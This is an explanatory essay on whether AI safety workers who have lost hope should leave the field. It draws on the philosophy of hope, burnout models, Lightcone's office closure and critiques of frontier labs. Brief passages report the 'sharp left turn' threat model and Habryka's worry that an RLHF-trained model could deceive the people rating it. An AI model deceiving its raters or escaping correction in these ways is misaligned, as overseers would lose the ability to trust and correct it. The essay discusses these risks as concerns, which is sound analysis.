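# Whether people who have lost hope in AI safety should stop working on it

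## What it means to lose hope, and what it means to stop

AI safety is work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. Technical researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend (the "alignment" problem), test models for dangerous abilities, and study what happens inside them. The rest of the work is policy, governance and campaigning. Some people who work on AI safety no longer expect it to succeed, and some have come to distrust the organisations doing it. Whether they should stop depends on what they have lost hope in and what they would stop doing.

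The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. These numbers are rough, because the estimate for each organisation is what the post calls an intuitive guess, made after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published output. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have safety teams. The post estimates 40 technical people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, though commenters thought the first two figures were low. Non-profits include METR, with 31 people who evaluate models. Governments run bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (75 people across both kinds of work) and the European AI Office (50). Campaign groups such as Pause AI employ a few dozen more. Independent researchers also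 contribute, but a list of organisations probably misses many of them.

The labs have an awkward place in this picture, since they employ safety researchers and also build the technology that those researchers worry about.

### Hope and effort

The forum post *Fighting without hope* (Akash, 2023) separates epistemic hope, which means thinking that a plan is likely to work and to matter, from emotional hope, which means feeling good about the plan whatever odds one gives it. It defines effort as the time, energy and resources a person gives to the plan. Its three invented characters all work hard but differ in how much of each kind of hope they have. Alice gives her plan an 80% chance and feels good about it. Bob gives his less than 10% but takes pride in it anyway. Carol gives hers the same odds as Bob and feels frustrated and hopeless.

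Akash uses the distinction to explain why some people thought that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment since the early 2000s, had given up. If someone declares in a sombre tone that the odds of survival are 0%, readers see that both kinds of hope are gone and assume that the effort has stopped too. MIRI's staff were still doing research, writing, outreach and mentorship.

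Philosophers use the word "hope" more broadly. On the standard account, to hope for an outcome is to desire it and believe it possible (*Hope*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2017). In J. P. Day's 1969 version, the person need only think the outcome has "some degree of probability, however small". R. S. Downie, in 1963, excluded outcomes that are certain or merely logically possible, but included improbable ones. The standard account sets no minimum probability because it requires only a belief that the desired outcome can happen. A person can therefore hope for something, such as a miraculous cure, while expecting it not to happen. Optimism is a different attitude, because it involves thinking the outcome more likely than not.

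Epistemic hope is therefore closer to what philosophers call optimism than to what they call hope. A researcher who gives her plan a 2% chance of success has no epistemic hope, but on the standard account she still hopes, as long as she wants the plan to work and thinks success is possible. Whether her hope is reasonable is less settled, since some philosophers, including Darrel Moellendorf and Katie Stockdale, hold that rational hope requires some minimum probability.

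The standard account also has a known weakness, which philosophers call the despair objection. Bob and Carol want the same kind of outcome and give it the same odds, so the account cannot explain why Carol despairs and Bob does not. Andrew Chignell answers the objection by adding attention. A hopeful person dwells on the outcome as possible, while a despairing person dwells on it as improbable. Ariel Meirav instead adds the person's attitude toward whatever outside factor the outcome depends on. People hope if they regard that factor as good and despair if they do not. Critics point out that people under unjust governments sometimes hope while thinking badly of those in power, so Meirav's condition cannot hold in every case. It does fit one kind of disillusionment in AI safety, in which a person's estimate of the odds has not changed but they no longer trust the companies and funders the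 outcome depends on.

People can also forecast a low chance of success without being confident in the forecast. One commenter on *Fighting without hope* put the chance of success below 1% within their own model of the world, but had little confidence in the model, and called that wider uncertainty "sort of hope-adjacent". So some people who have lost epistemic hope are sure of failure, while others only cannot see a route to success. New information should change the second group's minds more easily.

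### What a person can lose hope in, and how a person can stop

Akash's definitions apply to a plan, but people also lose hope in the cause, which here means preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, and in the institutions that do the work. A researcher who studies the insides of neural networks may decide that her method will never keep pace with larger models, and still think that an international treaty could work. A policy adviser may believe that the problem is soluble but doubt that his employer is trying to solve it. Losing hope in the cause is more sweeping, because if nothing can prevent the catastrophe, no plan can. The failure of one or more plans is some evidence about how hard the problem is, but it doesn't show that every other plan will fail.

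"Stopping" can also mean several things. In the narrowest sense, it means leaving an employer, as when a researcher moves from a frontier lab to a government institute and continues much the same work. Someone can also stay in the field and change method, as MIRI did. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) reported that the institute had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time and had made public communication and policy change its top priority, while still supporting some technical research. The 2025 headcount lists MIRI twice, as a technical organisation that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy organisation founded that same year, so an observer could easily mistake its change of method for an exit.

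Leaving the field, whether for another cause or for private life, is a larger step. People who fund the work, or who build things for others to use, can also withdraw their support, as Lightcone Infrastructure did when it closed its shared offices in Berkeley in 2023. A funder's decision has wider effects than a resignation because it can end the work of people who still have hope.

Which of these ways of stopping makes sense depends on what a person has lost hope in. Someone who doubts a method has reason to look for a better one, and someone who distrusts a lab has reason to leave it. Neither has reason yet to leave the field, although a person who has tried several methods and employers may reasonably start to wonder whether they should.

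A person's effort can fall without a decision to stop. They may keep the job and do less of it, or burn out, which means lasting work-related exhaustion and loss of motivation. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* attributes most burnout in the field to a lack of hope rather than overwork, but this claim is based on the author's personal impression, not a survey.

### Chance of success and marginal contribution

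Suppose a river is rising. In one town, 2,000 volunteers are piling sandbags on a levee that will almost certainly hold. Downstream, ten people are trying to save a levee that will probably give way. One more volunteer would make hardly any difference in the first town, but might raise the chance of saving the second levee from 5% to 8%. A volunteer who wants to prevent a flood should go downstream, even though the levee there will probably still fail.

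Let *p₁* be the chance of success if a particular person does the work, and *p₀* the chance if that person does not. The person's marginal contribution is the difference, *p₁ − p₀*, which for the eleventh volunteer is three percentage points. Gloomy forecasts about AI are usually about *p₁*. To decide whether to keep working, a person needs an estimate of the difference and some idea of what else they could do with the time.

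The value of *p₀* depends partly on what other people would do, which is the problem of replaceability. If someone equally able would take the job as soon as its holder left, *p₀* is almost as high as *p₁* and the holder's contribution is close to nothing, however important the job is.

A person's contribution to the chance of success can't be larger than that chance. Someone who sincerely believes the chance is zero therefore can't also claim to be improving it, but someone who puts it at 5%, or even 1%, could be. A person's work can also lower the chance of success. Akash cautions that work with a small probability of reducing the risk may have an equally small probability of increasing it, and if the harm is more likely than the benefit, stopping helps.

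People confuse the two quantities in both directions. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes people who care about survival but believe that nothing they can do has a decent chance of securing it, so they do nothing instead of whatever has the best chance. They treat a low *p₁* as a zero difference. Others make the opposite mistake and assume that their own work must be decisive to be worth doing. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* calls it delusional to work on the problem in the belief that one can fix it single-handedly, because averting the danger will take many people who each do a small part, and even they may fail. In a field of roughly 1,100 people, most contributions will be small.

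### Corruption of people and of institutions

People who lose hope in institutions often call them corrupt, which can mean two things. One is personal corruption, in which the rewards and pressures of a role distort someone's judgement or conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* describes it as damage to character, particularly to the virtues a role requires, such as impartiality in a judge. One of its examples is an honest accountant who begins to falsify the books because his managers want it and because only that salary pays for the life he is used to.

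Institutional corruption is an organisation's drift away from the purpose that justifies it. It need not involve a crime. Before 1977, American companies could legally offer bribes to win foreign contracts, but the bribes were still corrupt.

Lessig (2013), in *Institutional Corruption Defined*, uses a narrower definition of institutional corruption. The influence must be systemic, meaning regular and predictable, and strategic, meaning that others use it to make the institution deviate. It is legal, or even ethical by current standards, but it undermines the institution's effectiveness by diverting it from its purpose or weakening its ability to achieve that purpose. Money is the most common such influence. Ideology in a judiciary would also count, but simple laziness would not. Lessig compares the effect to a magnet pulling a compass needle away from north.

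Decent people with the best intentions can still produce harm inside such an institution. A lab can therefore drift off course even when its staff are sincere, so its drift doesn't prove that they have bad character. Institutional and personal corruption do tend to occur together, because an institution that has lost its way often rewards people for dropping the virtues their roles require.

Lessig defines corruption as deviation from whatever purpose an institution has, so even the Mafia could be corrupted, whereas the philosopher Seumas Miller counts only institutions that serve some human good. On Lessig's definition, the pull of profit may corrupt a frontier lab that exists to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit, but not one that exists to make money. Anyone who calls a lab corrupt therefore needs to say what the lab is for. Lessig adds that calling an institution corrupt does not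 settle whether anybody should intervene, because the drawbacks of reform may outweigh its benefits.

Miller also separates corruption from corrosion, which is institutional damage that nobody could have avoided. His example is a court system that slowly loses funding, whose overworked magistrates don't notice that their judgments are getting worse. If they notice and could get more money but do nothing, the corrosion has arguably become corruption. Someone who has seen an organisation drift and stays is more like the magistrates who noticed.

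### How the question arose

People were already pessimistic about AI before the events below, which are listed in order and led to a public argument about whether and how to keep working on AI safety.

- In late 2021 MIRI published a series of conversations about the prospects for alignment. The phrase "dying with dignity" already ran through them, as Ladish recalls in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*.
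- On April Fool's Day 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, published the "Death with Dignity" essay, which presented human extinction as very likely. Ladish was among those who replied.
- In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has supplied AI safety with many of its people and much of its money.
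- In March 2023 Akash posted *Fighting without hope*, and Lightcone closed its offices. By April, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* had gathered a list of resources for people struggling with the outlook.
- In 2024 MIRI announced its turn to public communication and policy.
- In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The following month a post on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed the standard advice to move into AI safety.
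- In May 2026 abrahamrowe (2026), in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, compared the mood around effective altruism with the months before FTX fell, when money was pouring in and the writer had been on the verge of leaving.

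## The case for stopping because the work will not help

The plainest reason to stop is that the work is very unlikely to do any good. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* advises people in the field who are miserable to first assess rationally how likely their work is to help, and to stop if they conclude that it is too unlikely. On this view, the misery is a signal to take seriously, and exercise, meditation, medication and time off probably won't cure it. The post's author knows many people who took weeks or months away and came back to the same problem.

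The advice is rightly about a person's marginal contribution, not humanity's overall odds. Work with a small chance of success can be worth doing if enough is at stake, and the post makes an exception for work that will probably fail but has high expected value. If people doing such work feel discouraged, the post treats that as a motivation problem, because humans did not evolve to be motivated by expected value.

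The case for stopping is strong for the remaining people, whose contribution is too small to justify the work even given the stakes. They give up years they could have spent doing some other good or enjoying themselves, without making anyone safer. If they are right about how soon AI will arrive, they may not have many such years left.

### Whether to trust the hopelessness

Depression also causes hopelessness, so a person can mistake a symptom for a judgment about AI safety. The post suggests two checks. First, if most plans look futile to the person, including plans that have nothing to do with AI, the hopelessness is probably a symptom. Second, if the person was depressed when they still had hope for AI safety, or was in good spirits for years while giving the field low odds, their low mood probably has another cause.

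A person who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years has a reason to see little point in a pension or a long degree, so their gloom about other plans may come from the forecast rather than from depression. Loss of interest in things they would normally enjoy this week, such as dinner with friends, would be stronger evidence of depression. Checking whether the forecast or the depression came first isn't decisive either, because people may bear a bleak forecast for three years and stop being able to bear it in the fourth. Even when the depression clearly came first, the forecast could still be correct, so the person should make the estimate again when they are well, or ask someone who isn't depressed to make it.

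*Jessica McCurdy's shortform*, like the post, attributes burnout less to a culture of hard work than to uncertainty about a programme's value, but it draws on only about four cases and some conversations.

A pessimistic forecast can also be shaky because the person who holds it took it from others and can't check it. A reader commenting on *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* describes being in "the worst of both worlds". By his reading, most commenters on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field argues in public, think he is going to die and should quit his job and borrow money for an advanced degree in machine learning. He doesn't have the tools to evaluate whether they are right, so any pessimism he has relies on their judgment.

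Suppose someone who has lost hope has a model of the world that gives a 1% chance of success, but they only half trust it and would put the chance at 20% if it were wrong. Their overall estimate should be about 10%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the model is wrong. This is a good reason not to quit because of the 1% figure. But the higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean their work would help more. If it comes from the thought that AI might prove harmless for reasons nobody has foreseen, it raises the chance of success equally with and without their work, and their marginal contribution is unchanged. The higher estimate favours staying only if some of the unforeseen routes to success would need people like them.

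### A ceiling on useful pessimism

A more general argument comes from a discussion on LessWrong. If the problem is as hard as pessimists such as Yudkowsky, Soares and Connor Leahy believe, people probably can't do much about it, and the rational response is to leave for something else worthwhile. On this view, anyone who stays in AI safety or AI governance has to assume that the problem is easier than that, so there is a rough limit to how pessimistic a person can be and still have a reason to do the work.

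Useful work seems to need a feedback loop, meaning a way to try a method, see whether it worked and correct it. Soares has written about a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Researchers could not practise for this, because their methods would look fine until the turn came, and after it the AI might be too capable for anyone to correct. On the ceiling argument, someone who expects a sharp left turn has already given up the assumption that would make their experiments worth running, which is that they can get this kind of feedback.

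One more researcher also adds nothing if the problem is easy, because companies will solve it in the ordinary course of making products that work. Effort matters most if the problem is too hard for companies to solve this way but easy enough for additional research to solve.

Koch (2024) explains in *Why I am no longer thinking about/working on AI safety* that he left for reasons of this kind. He believes that people can permanently end their own suffering, using methods that he says thousands of people have verified in their own experience, and he asks whether to do that first or make AI safe first. He thinks AI safety should come first if transformative AI will arrive in ten years and will certainly cause extinction unless people do one particular thing, and that thing is easy. The further the real world is from this, the weaker the reason to put off ending one's own suffering. The reason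 is weaker if people cannot or will not solve the problem in time, or if it will get solved without extra effort, though Koch doesn't find the latter particularly likely. His decision therefore depends on how tractable the problem is and how much one person can do to help solve it.

Koch weighs the choice by suffering. He allows only one valid reason for putting AI first, that a person expects to gain more freedom from suffering after AI arrives than they lose by waiting. Most people who work on extinction risk would reject that measure, because they care whether other people live and not only whether they suffer. Koch also asks why someone could not pursue the end of suffering and keep AI safety as a day job. This question weakens his case for leaving, since few people face the strict choice he sets up for illustration.

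Elizabeth, a LessWrong writer, describes a friend who spent years working on existential risk. He came to think the risks were larger and that he could do less about them, and the second change mattered more. He eventually gave up normal work to play video games, because the enjoyment was worth more to him than anything he expected to accomplish. He still takes on occasional short projects when they seem especially useful or fun. Elizabeth likes the example because it shows that a high estimate of the danger can be "all the more reason to play video games". She doesn't want retirement to become fashionable, but she admires him for working out his own answer under heavy social pressure to reach a different one.

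One reply to her suggested that games might also appeal to such a person because they restore a feeling of control, since a player can always finish a quest, whereas the fate of the world seems out of reach. Another reply pointed out that the choice depends on how much someone cares about the universe compared with their own well-being. That seems right, so two people with the same forecast and the same abilities could reasonably make opposite choices.

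The ceiling argument depends on the pessimist being nearly certain that nothing can work. A researcher who gives 90% to worlds where nothing can work and 10% to worlds where effort matters still has a tenth of the reason to work that she would have if she were sure effort mattered. Whether that is enough depends on what else she could do. She should also choose her work as if effort matters, because if nothing can work, her choice makes no difference.

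The claim about feedback loops can also be disputed. In a discussion on *Eli's shortform feed*, one participant describes researchers who see the lack of good feedback as the central fact about alignment research, and suspects that some extremely bright people are 100 or 1,000 times better than others at avoiding confirmation bias. If so, a few people might make progress by careful thought where experiments can't guide them. But someone with strong confirmation bias would probably count themselves among those few.

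The feedback problem also applies mainly to technical alignment. A campaign for a treaty to stop companies from building dangerous systems doesn't depend on testing whether an alignment method survives a sharp left turn. MIRI's move from research to communication and policy is consistent with this. The ceiling argument applies to MIRI's staff only if politics is as hopeless as research, and the difficulty of testing alignment methods doesn't show that it is.

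### When nobody can see the harm

Weak feedback also means that work can go wrong for years before anyone notices. *changing the world for the worse* is a memoir by someone who joined an effective altruist organisation straight out of college and quit, burned out and disillusioned, in the month that FTX collapsed. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were racing each other, and it seemed to the author that all the investment in AI safety had mainly sped up AI. The author now refuses to aim for a big impact without being certain it will be positive, and regards such certainty as hubris.

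One commenter agreed that the world would be better off if some AI safety people stopped working on AI, but thought certainty was too high a standard, since almost nobody in any line of work could meet it.

Another commenter gave a more careful argument for caution. A parent who wants their child to live a long life should want strangers to take every action that looks good on balance, provided the strangers' mistakes are as often too gloomy as too hopeful. In AI safety the mistakes probably lean one way. A researcher may decide that building AI sooner is slightly safer because there will be less spare computing hardware for it to use. That estimate is very uncertain, and no result will correct it for years. Meanwhile companies, investors and curious engineers, many of them the researcher's friends or funders, want to build AI quickly. People pass on arguments that favour building more often,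 and those arguments come to feel more plausible without anyone lying. Even if the researcher's own judgement is honest and slightly better than chance, this pressure may outweigh it, and a conscientious person's work then helps the people who want to go fast.

This argument is better than the memoir's because it explains why good intentions and intelligence might not protect someone. Its author does not conclude that people should quit, but suggests taking smaller actions whose benefits will be visible soon and building up to larger ones that still give clear feedback.

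Another reply was that when ethical people quit, they leave decisions about AI to whoever will take the biggest risks. This worries people who have some influence, but it shouldn't worry someone who has concluded that their contribution is close to zero, since they have almost no influence to give up.

### Willpower as credit

Even people whose work is worth doing may find they can't go on with it. *Ayn Rand’s model of “living money”; and an upside of burnout* (Salamon, 2024) offers an explanation based on an economic metaphor.

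In the novelist Ayn Rand's ideal economy, people can earn money only by making something that others want, so anyone who wants money has to attend to what people need and how the world works. People with savings can neglect this for a while, because they can pay for work that makes no sense to those doing it. An entrepreneur might spend savings on a factory that has a real chance of making something valuable. If the bet succeeds, the entrepreneur gets back more than they spent, and Salamon calls such money "living". An heir might instead spend with no interest in how value is created. One of Rand's characters inherits a bank and lends to people because they are pitiable, though they are unlikely to repay, until the bank fails and many depositors lose their savings. Money used this way is "dead", and bankruptcy eventually takes it out of the economy.

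Salamon then applies the same structure to the mind. People have bottom-up processes, which they share with young children and animals, that lead them to eat when hungry or walk when restless. They also have a conscious planner that works in words and can foresee benefits those processes can't. Willpower is in effect credit that the rest of the mind gives the planner. The planner might spend it on making a person go on a series of disappointing first dates. If a good relationship results, the planner gets back more willpower than it spent, because the rest of the mind has learned to trust it.

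Willpower is living when the planner treats each demand it makes as a bet that may fail, whereas with dead willpower the planner pursues something it has labelled "good" and has forgotten that it is betting. Burnout comes when the planner's credit runs out and the deeper processes no longer follow its suggestions. Dead willpower often ends this way, but living willpower can too, if enough honest bets fail. Burned-out people can do almost nothing except what motivates them from the bottom up, but this makes it easier to find out what does motivate them and which small efforts quickly restore some willpower.

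If the model is right, people without hope will probably find AI safety work hard to sustain. The reward is that a catastrophe doesn't happen years from now, and they may never learn whether they helped prevent it. Unless the work is rewarding in some other way, such as through interesting problems or good colleagues, it uses up their motivation without restoring it.

But the credit in this model depends on what the work gives the worker, which can differ a good deal from what it does for the world. Someone could spend decades on a pleasant project that helps nobody, or burn out in a year on a tedious but important one. So burnout is good evidence that a person can't continue in the same way, but only weak evidence that the work was useless.

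Salamon calls this an oversimplified toy model that has helped at least a couple of people. In a later comment, the writer, apparently Salamon again, reports still referring to the model about once a week but suspects that it is somehow incorrect or "leaving something out". Among other things, it lacks an account of how some kinds of caring let people unite for a long time in the service of something outside themselves. That is a large gap for this question, because people who carry on for years without expecting success are doing just that.

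In *You're not burning out because you're tired*, a post co-written with the AI model Claude, Torges (2026) cites Salamon and asks why people keep putting effort into work that gives them nothing back. He describes burnout as an energy imbalance, in which people put more into their work than they get back in meaning, autonomy, connection and a sense of accomplishment. This is why one person can work 70 hours a week without burning out while another burns out on 35. The imbalance usually corrects itself, because people who feel bad about a job try to improve it and leave if they can't.

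Torges thinks serious burnout also requires feeling unable to leave. Some people can't afford to leave, but among effective altruists he thinks the obstacle is more often identity. They believe that any problem they can see is theirs to solve, that the expected value of staying is enormous, and that the organisation would collapse without them. Torges spent about two years in a job that kept getting slightly better and then worse. One day he came into the office and suddenly could not work at all.

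If he is right, the people with the best reasons to stop may be among the least able to act on them. He suggests they ask whether they could leave, rather than whether they will, and treat a strong feeling that they couldn't as a danger sign. This also complicates the diagnosis of hopelessness, because it implies that a person without hope who felt free to leave would probably leave rather than burn out.

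### Who is left

When one of these arguments persuades a pessimist to leave the field, the field looks more optimistic. Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance of success at 1%, 3%, 5% and so on up to 19%. Their average is 10%. If the five with the lowest estimates leave, the average rises to 15%. A newcomer who asks the people still working on the problem will hear a figure 50% higher, even though nobody has changed their mind and nothing about AI has improved.

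The process can repeat. The researchers at 11% and 13% are now below the average of their colleagues, and if they leave too, the average rises to 17%. Elizabeth mentions "evaporative cooling" as a common explanation of why groups grow more extreme. The name comes from physics, where a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape, much as a group becomes more hopeful on average when its least hopeful members leave.

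The numbers are invented, and real departures depend on what people think they can contribute. A researcher who puts the chance of success at 19% but feels replaceable may leave, while one who puts it at 1% stays. MIRI's staff are among the field's most pessimistic people, and many of them are still working. People who think AI poses little danger also rarely take jobs preventing it. That raises the field's estimate of the danger, while departures by people who have lost hope raise its estimate of the chance of success.

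Still, someone thinking of leaving shouldn't take much reassurance from the optimism of those who remain, because optimism may be part of why they stayed. But they should also ask why their own estimate is so far from other people's. If all ten researchers had roughly the same information and ability, much of the spread between 1% and 19% is probably error, and the person at 1% has probably erred furthest toward pessimism. That person should move some way toward 10% before deciding anything, and the person at 19% should lower their estimate. The relevant average is that of the original ten, including those who have already left.

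## The case that staying supports corrupt institutions

Work that does no good mostly wastes the time of the person doing it. But if the work strengthens an organisation that is making catastrophe more likely, it also endangers other people. Several people who have left AI safety institutions, or withdrawn support from them, have given this as a reason.

### What a worker gives an institution

A safety researcher at a frontier lab gives her employer more than research. Her work may improve its products, since customers prefer a model that follows instructions. Her reputation makes the company look careful, which may help it resist stricter regulation. Idealistic engineers are more willing to apply to a company where people they admire already work. She also tends to avoid criticizing the company publicly, because of her contract or loyalty to colleagues.

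While she has hope, she can accept all this for the sake of doing useful work. Once she loses hope, the company still has her labour, her reputation, the recruits she attracts and her silence, but she has lost her reason for providing them. On this argument, she should then leave. People at non-profits and funders can reason the same way if they think the wider field supplies the labs with staff and ideas.

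Suppose her work lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 in a million, while her support for the company raises it by 1 in a million. On balance, she lowers it by 1 in a million. She then decides that her research lowers the chance by only 0.5 in a million. On that estimate, her job raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 in a million, although the company hasn't changed.

She needs evidence for both numbers. If her support did no harm, a benefit of 0.5 in a million would still be a benefit, and her only objection to staying would be that she had better things to do. The fall from 2 to 0.5 also has to come from something she has learned about her own contribution, such as that her managers ignore her results, and not just from a gloomier view of humanity's prospects.

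Pessimism may also shrink the benefit and the harm together. Suppose she comes to think there is a nine in ten chance that the catastrophe will happen whatever anyone does. Her work then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 in a million instead of 2, and her support for the company raises it by 0.1 in a million instead of 1. She is achieving much less than she hoped, but still doing more good than harm. She would conclude that staying does more harm than good only if she lost more confidence in her work than in the company's power to do damage.

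Harms unrelated to the catastrophe are an exception. If her employer cheats its customers, they lose money however AI turns out, and that loss counts for more as the benefit of her staying shrinks.

### The Lightcone offices

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, acted on a version of this argument in 2023 when it closed its shared office in Berkeley. The office had opened in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related projects. Three organisations had their main offices there, and young researchers from the SERI MATS training programme came for months at a time. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), by Lightcone's leader, Oliver Habryka, and his colleague Ben Pace, includes the messages that explained the closure to users. It estimates that 500 to 600 people used the office, including guests and people who came to parties. The project cost roughly $3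 million in total, including a second floor that Lightcone rented for several months.

Pace announced the news in LessWrong's *Open and Welcome Thread February 2023* (2023). Lightcone had planned to move the offices into a hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, but Habryka decided on a clean break.

Habryka had valued the offices because he thought the surrounding network of effective altruists, alignment researchers and rationalists (the community around LessWrong, which tries to improve human reasoning) was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. If so, almost anything that helped the network grow was worth paying for. He had begun to doubt this before FTX collapsed, and afterwards his trust fell much further. He thought the network was likely enough to be harmful that he couldn't justify spending so much on growing it with so little selectivity.

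Habryka saw FTX as an extreme product of habits common in the network, such as a loose attitude to honesty and a readiness to pursue aggressive plans on a crude calculation of their consequences. He also believed the network had played a large part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. As he understood it, Anthropic planned to build powerful models, gain influence and then behave more responsibly than the other companies. That plan depends on its leaders being trustworthy, and Habryka thought he could judge their character only marginally better than he could have judged that of FTX's leaders. He was less sure how much the network had sped up AI. When a commenter recalled him suggesting more than a decade, he gave that about a 3% probability.

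Some of Pace's reasons were practical. Running two sites would take a lot of his time, an office is hard to experiment with once people rely on it, and few new projects had come out of this one. He also disliked who was benefiting. FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic had drawn resources from the network, while institutions whose values he shared, including MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, seemed to have closed or gone without support. For a year he had let people in largely because they were in good standing with the network, even when he knew of no great work they had done. One person he interviewed said they often couldn't tell whether newcomers were curious about research or working out how to be rewarded for it. Pace also remembered someone looking for the next Eliezer Yudkowsky. When he asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted, they admitted they knew little about him and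 had picked up the phrase from a colleague.

Habryka had doubts about his own motives. In October 2022, before FTX fell, he wrote in a list of worries that he felt alienated as his social world became more professional, and that people who feel this way often come up with "fancy rationalizations" for preferring how things used to be. He also felt threatened by the growing expectation that anyone in the field should have advanced machine-learning skills. His worries could still be right, but he might have formed some of them without evidence of harm.

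Pace also found evidence on the other side. He spoke to the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other users, and became more hopeful about building this kind of infrastructure because it had benefits he hadn't known about. One former user thought that being there had more than tripled how fast they learned about alignment.

It's also unclear how much support the closure removed. One commenter understood that the resident organisations had raised money for a new office within weeks, from the same pool of funders that supported Lightcone. If that is right, the network lost little when Lightcone stopped contributing. Replaceability can weaken the case for leaving as well as the case for staying, because someone else may provide the support a person withdraws.

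Lightcone did not leave the field. Habryka told a worried reader that he was very unlikely to cut back much on LessWrong. The team spent about another $6 million turning the hotel, which had cost $16.5 million, into a campus called Lighthaven. According to *The Lighthaven Campus is Open for Bookings*, Lightcone offered better prices to projects it thought good for the world but rented to a wide variety of people to cover its costs. Funders could also choose which parts of Lightcone's work to support. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) allocated $2.59 million of a two-year total of $2.96 million to LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The remaining $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else.

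In early 2025 a reader asked how Lightcone could regret an office and then open what looked like a more expensive one. Pace replied that the team had never decided physical spaces were unimportant, though it regretted investing in that ecosystem. He pointed to his original message, which had suggested replacing the permanent office with something like a continuing festival of workshops and retreats. A host who runs separate events can choose the guests each time instead of committing to the same people for years, as the owner of an office does.

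In his 2024 fundraising post, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that he still couldn't tell whether Lightcone's extended social circle had done more harm than good, and that the two were probably comparable in size. He also wrote that he thought no organisation had been more cost-effective than Lightcone at reducing the risk from AI over the previous five years. Both can be true if Lightcone reduces those harms, as he believes it does. But Lightcone still has to choose whom to support. Lighthaven later hosted an event at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke, and some donors reportedly regretted their gifts when they learned of its policy on AI labs.

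### Whether a person can direct their support

In *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world*, a September 2023 dialogue with the LessWrong user kave, Habryka compared his position to working for a company whose chief executive is easy to manipulate. He could build LessWrong well and still see it become mainly a source of recruits for AI companies. He called this a plain argument about expected value. If he mainly strengthened the network, and the network did more harm than good, he should "just go home or something".

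kave pointed out that someone could believe the network was harmful and conclude that they should work on fixing it. Habryka's conclusion needs a further premise, that his efforts mostly strengthen the network as it is. kave doubted this, because the head of a forum doesn't help everyone in it equally. He decides which posts to promote, whom to ban and which writers to recruit, and he can build features that encourage some kinds of discussion over others. kave also thought that the direct effects of a good project are usually large compared with whatever it does for the surrounding community.

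Habryka agreed that AI companies would find it hard to use clear explanations of the risk for their own purposes. But he feared he would have to offer the network more than explanations to attract money and staff, and he didn't think choosing posts well would have exposed FTX sooner or kept talented readers from joining the labs.

kave's point changes the worked example, because the harm need not stay at 1 in a million. If the researcher could keep her job and reduce the harm to 0.3, by refusing to appear in recruiting material, say, then even a benefit of 0.5 would leave her doing more good than harm. How far she can do this depends on her position. Habryka ran the forum he was worried about, while a junior employee of a frontier lab has little say over how the company uses her work or her name.

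### When the research itself is the harm

Choosing a better employer wouldn't help if the safety research itself made things worse. Habryka makes this charge against reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers use the comparisons to train the model to give answers people prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop RLHF, which makes models more pleasant and useful, and so easier to sell. Habryka guessed that RLHF research had removed an obstacle to commercial AI and brought in a great deal of investment, potentially setting off a race between Microsoft and Google.

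He also worried that a model trained this way can look aligned while it is still too weak to be dangerous, which gives people less reason to take the problem seriously. His other worry was that a much more capable model might learn to win approval by deceiving the people who rate it.

In the worked example, this would make the benefit negative instead of 2 in a million. The researcher would then have reason to stop even if her employer had done nothing wrong.

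Habryka also suspected that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the subject look legitimate. A commenter put this at 10–20% of the field, and Habryka replied that he would count essentially everyone on DeepMind's safety side. Rohin Shah, who works there, agreed that a good part of DeepMind's work, especially his own, had this aim, and he stood by it. But he thought it "pretty wild" to describe all of the work that way, and listed projects on understanding the insides of models, supervising them and getting them to reveal what they know. Another participant thought that persuading colleagues the danger is real was a reasonable goal in itself, which seems fair as long as those colleagues then act on it.

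Whether RLHF has done net harm depends heavily on how hard alignment is. RLHF makes models useful and well behaved, which is an early success if alignment is fairly easy, but if alignment is very hard, it has mostly brought money and false confidence. One reader of the closing messages had cut his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 80% to between 1% and 10%, and concluded that Lightcone's influence on AI had been massively positive. He and Habryka disagreed less about what the community had done than about what would result from it.

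### Elmore's case against working at a lab

In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Holly Elmore (2025), who campaigns with PauseAI for a halt to AI development, tells everyone at a frontier lab to quit. In 2016 she thought that people who cared about safety should try to join OpenAI, because a small company's culture might still be open to influence. She changed her mind around the release of ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and were clearly racing each other. She argues that one more employee cannot steer a firm of a thousand people that has duties to its investors, and that the firm will change the employee instead.

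She considers the labs' safety work ineffective, but she thinks the greater harm is that people, including many the labs don't employ, hold back from warning the public. Some keep quiet because they have signed non-disclosure agreements or hope to work at a lab one day. Others want to stay on good terms with friends who work at one, or take their friends' word that the labs are good.

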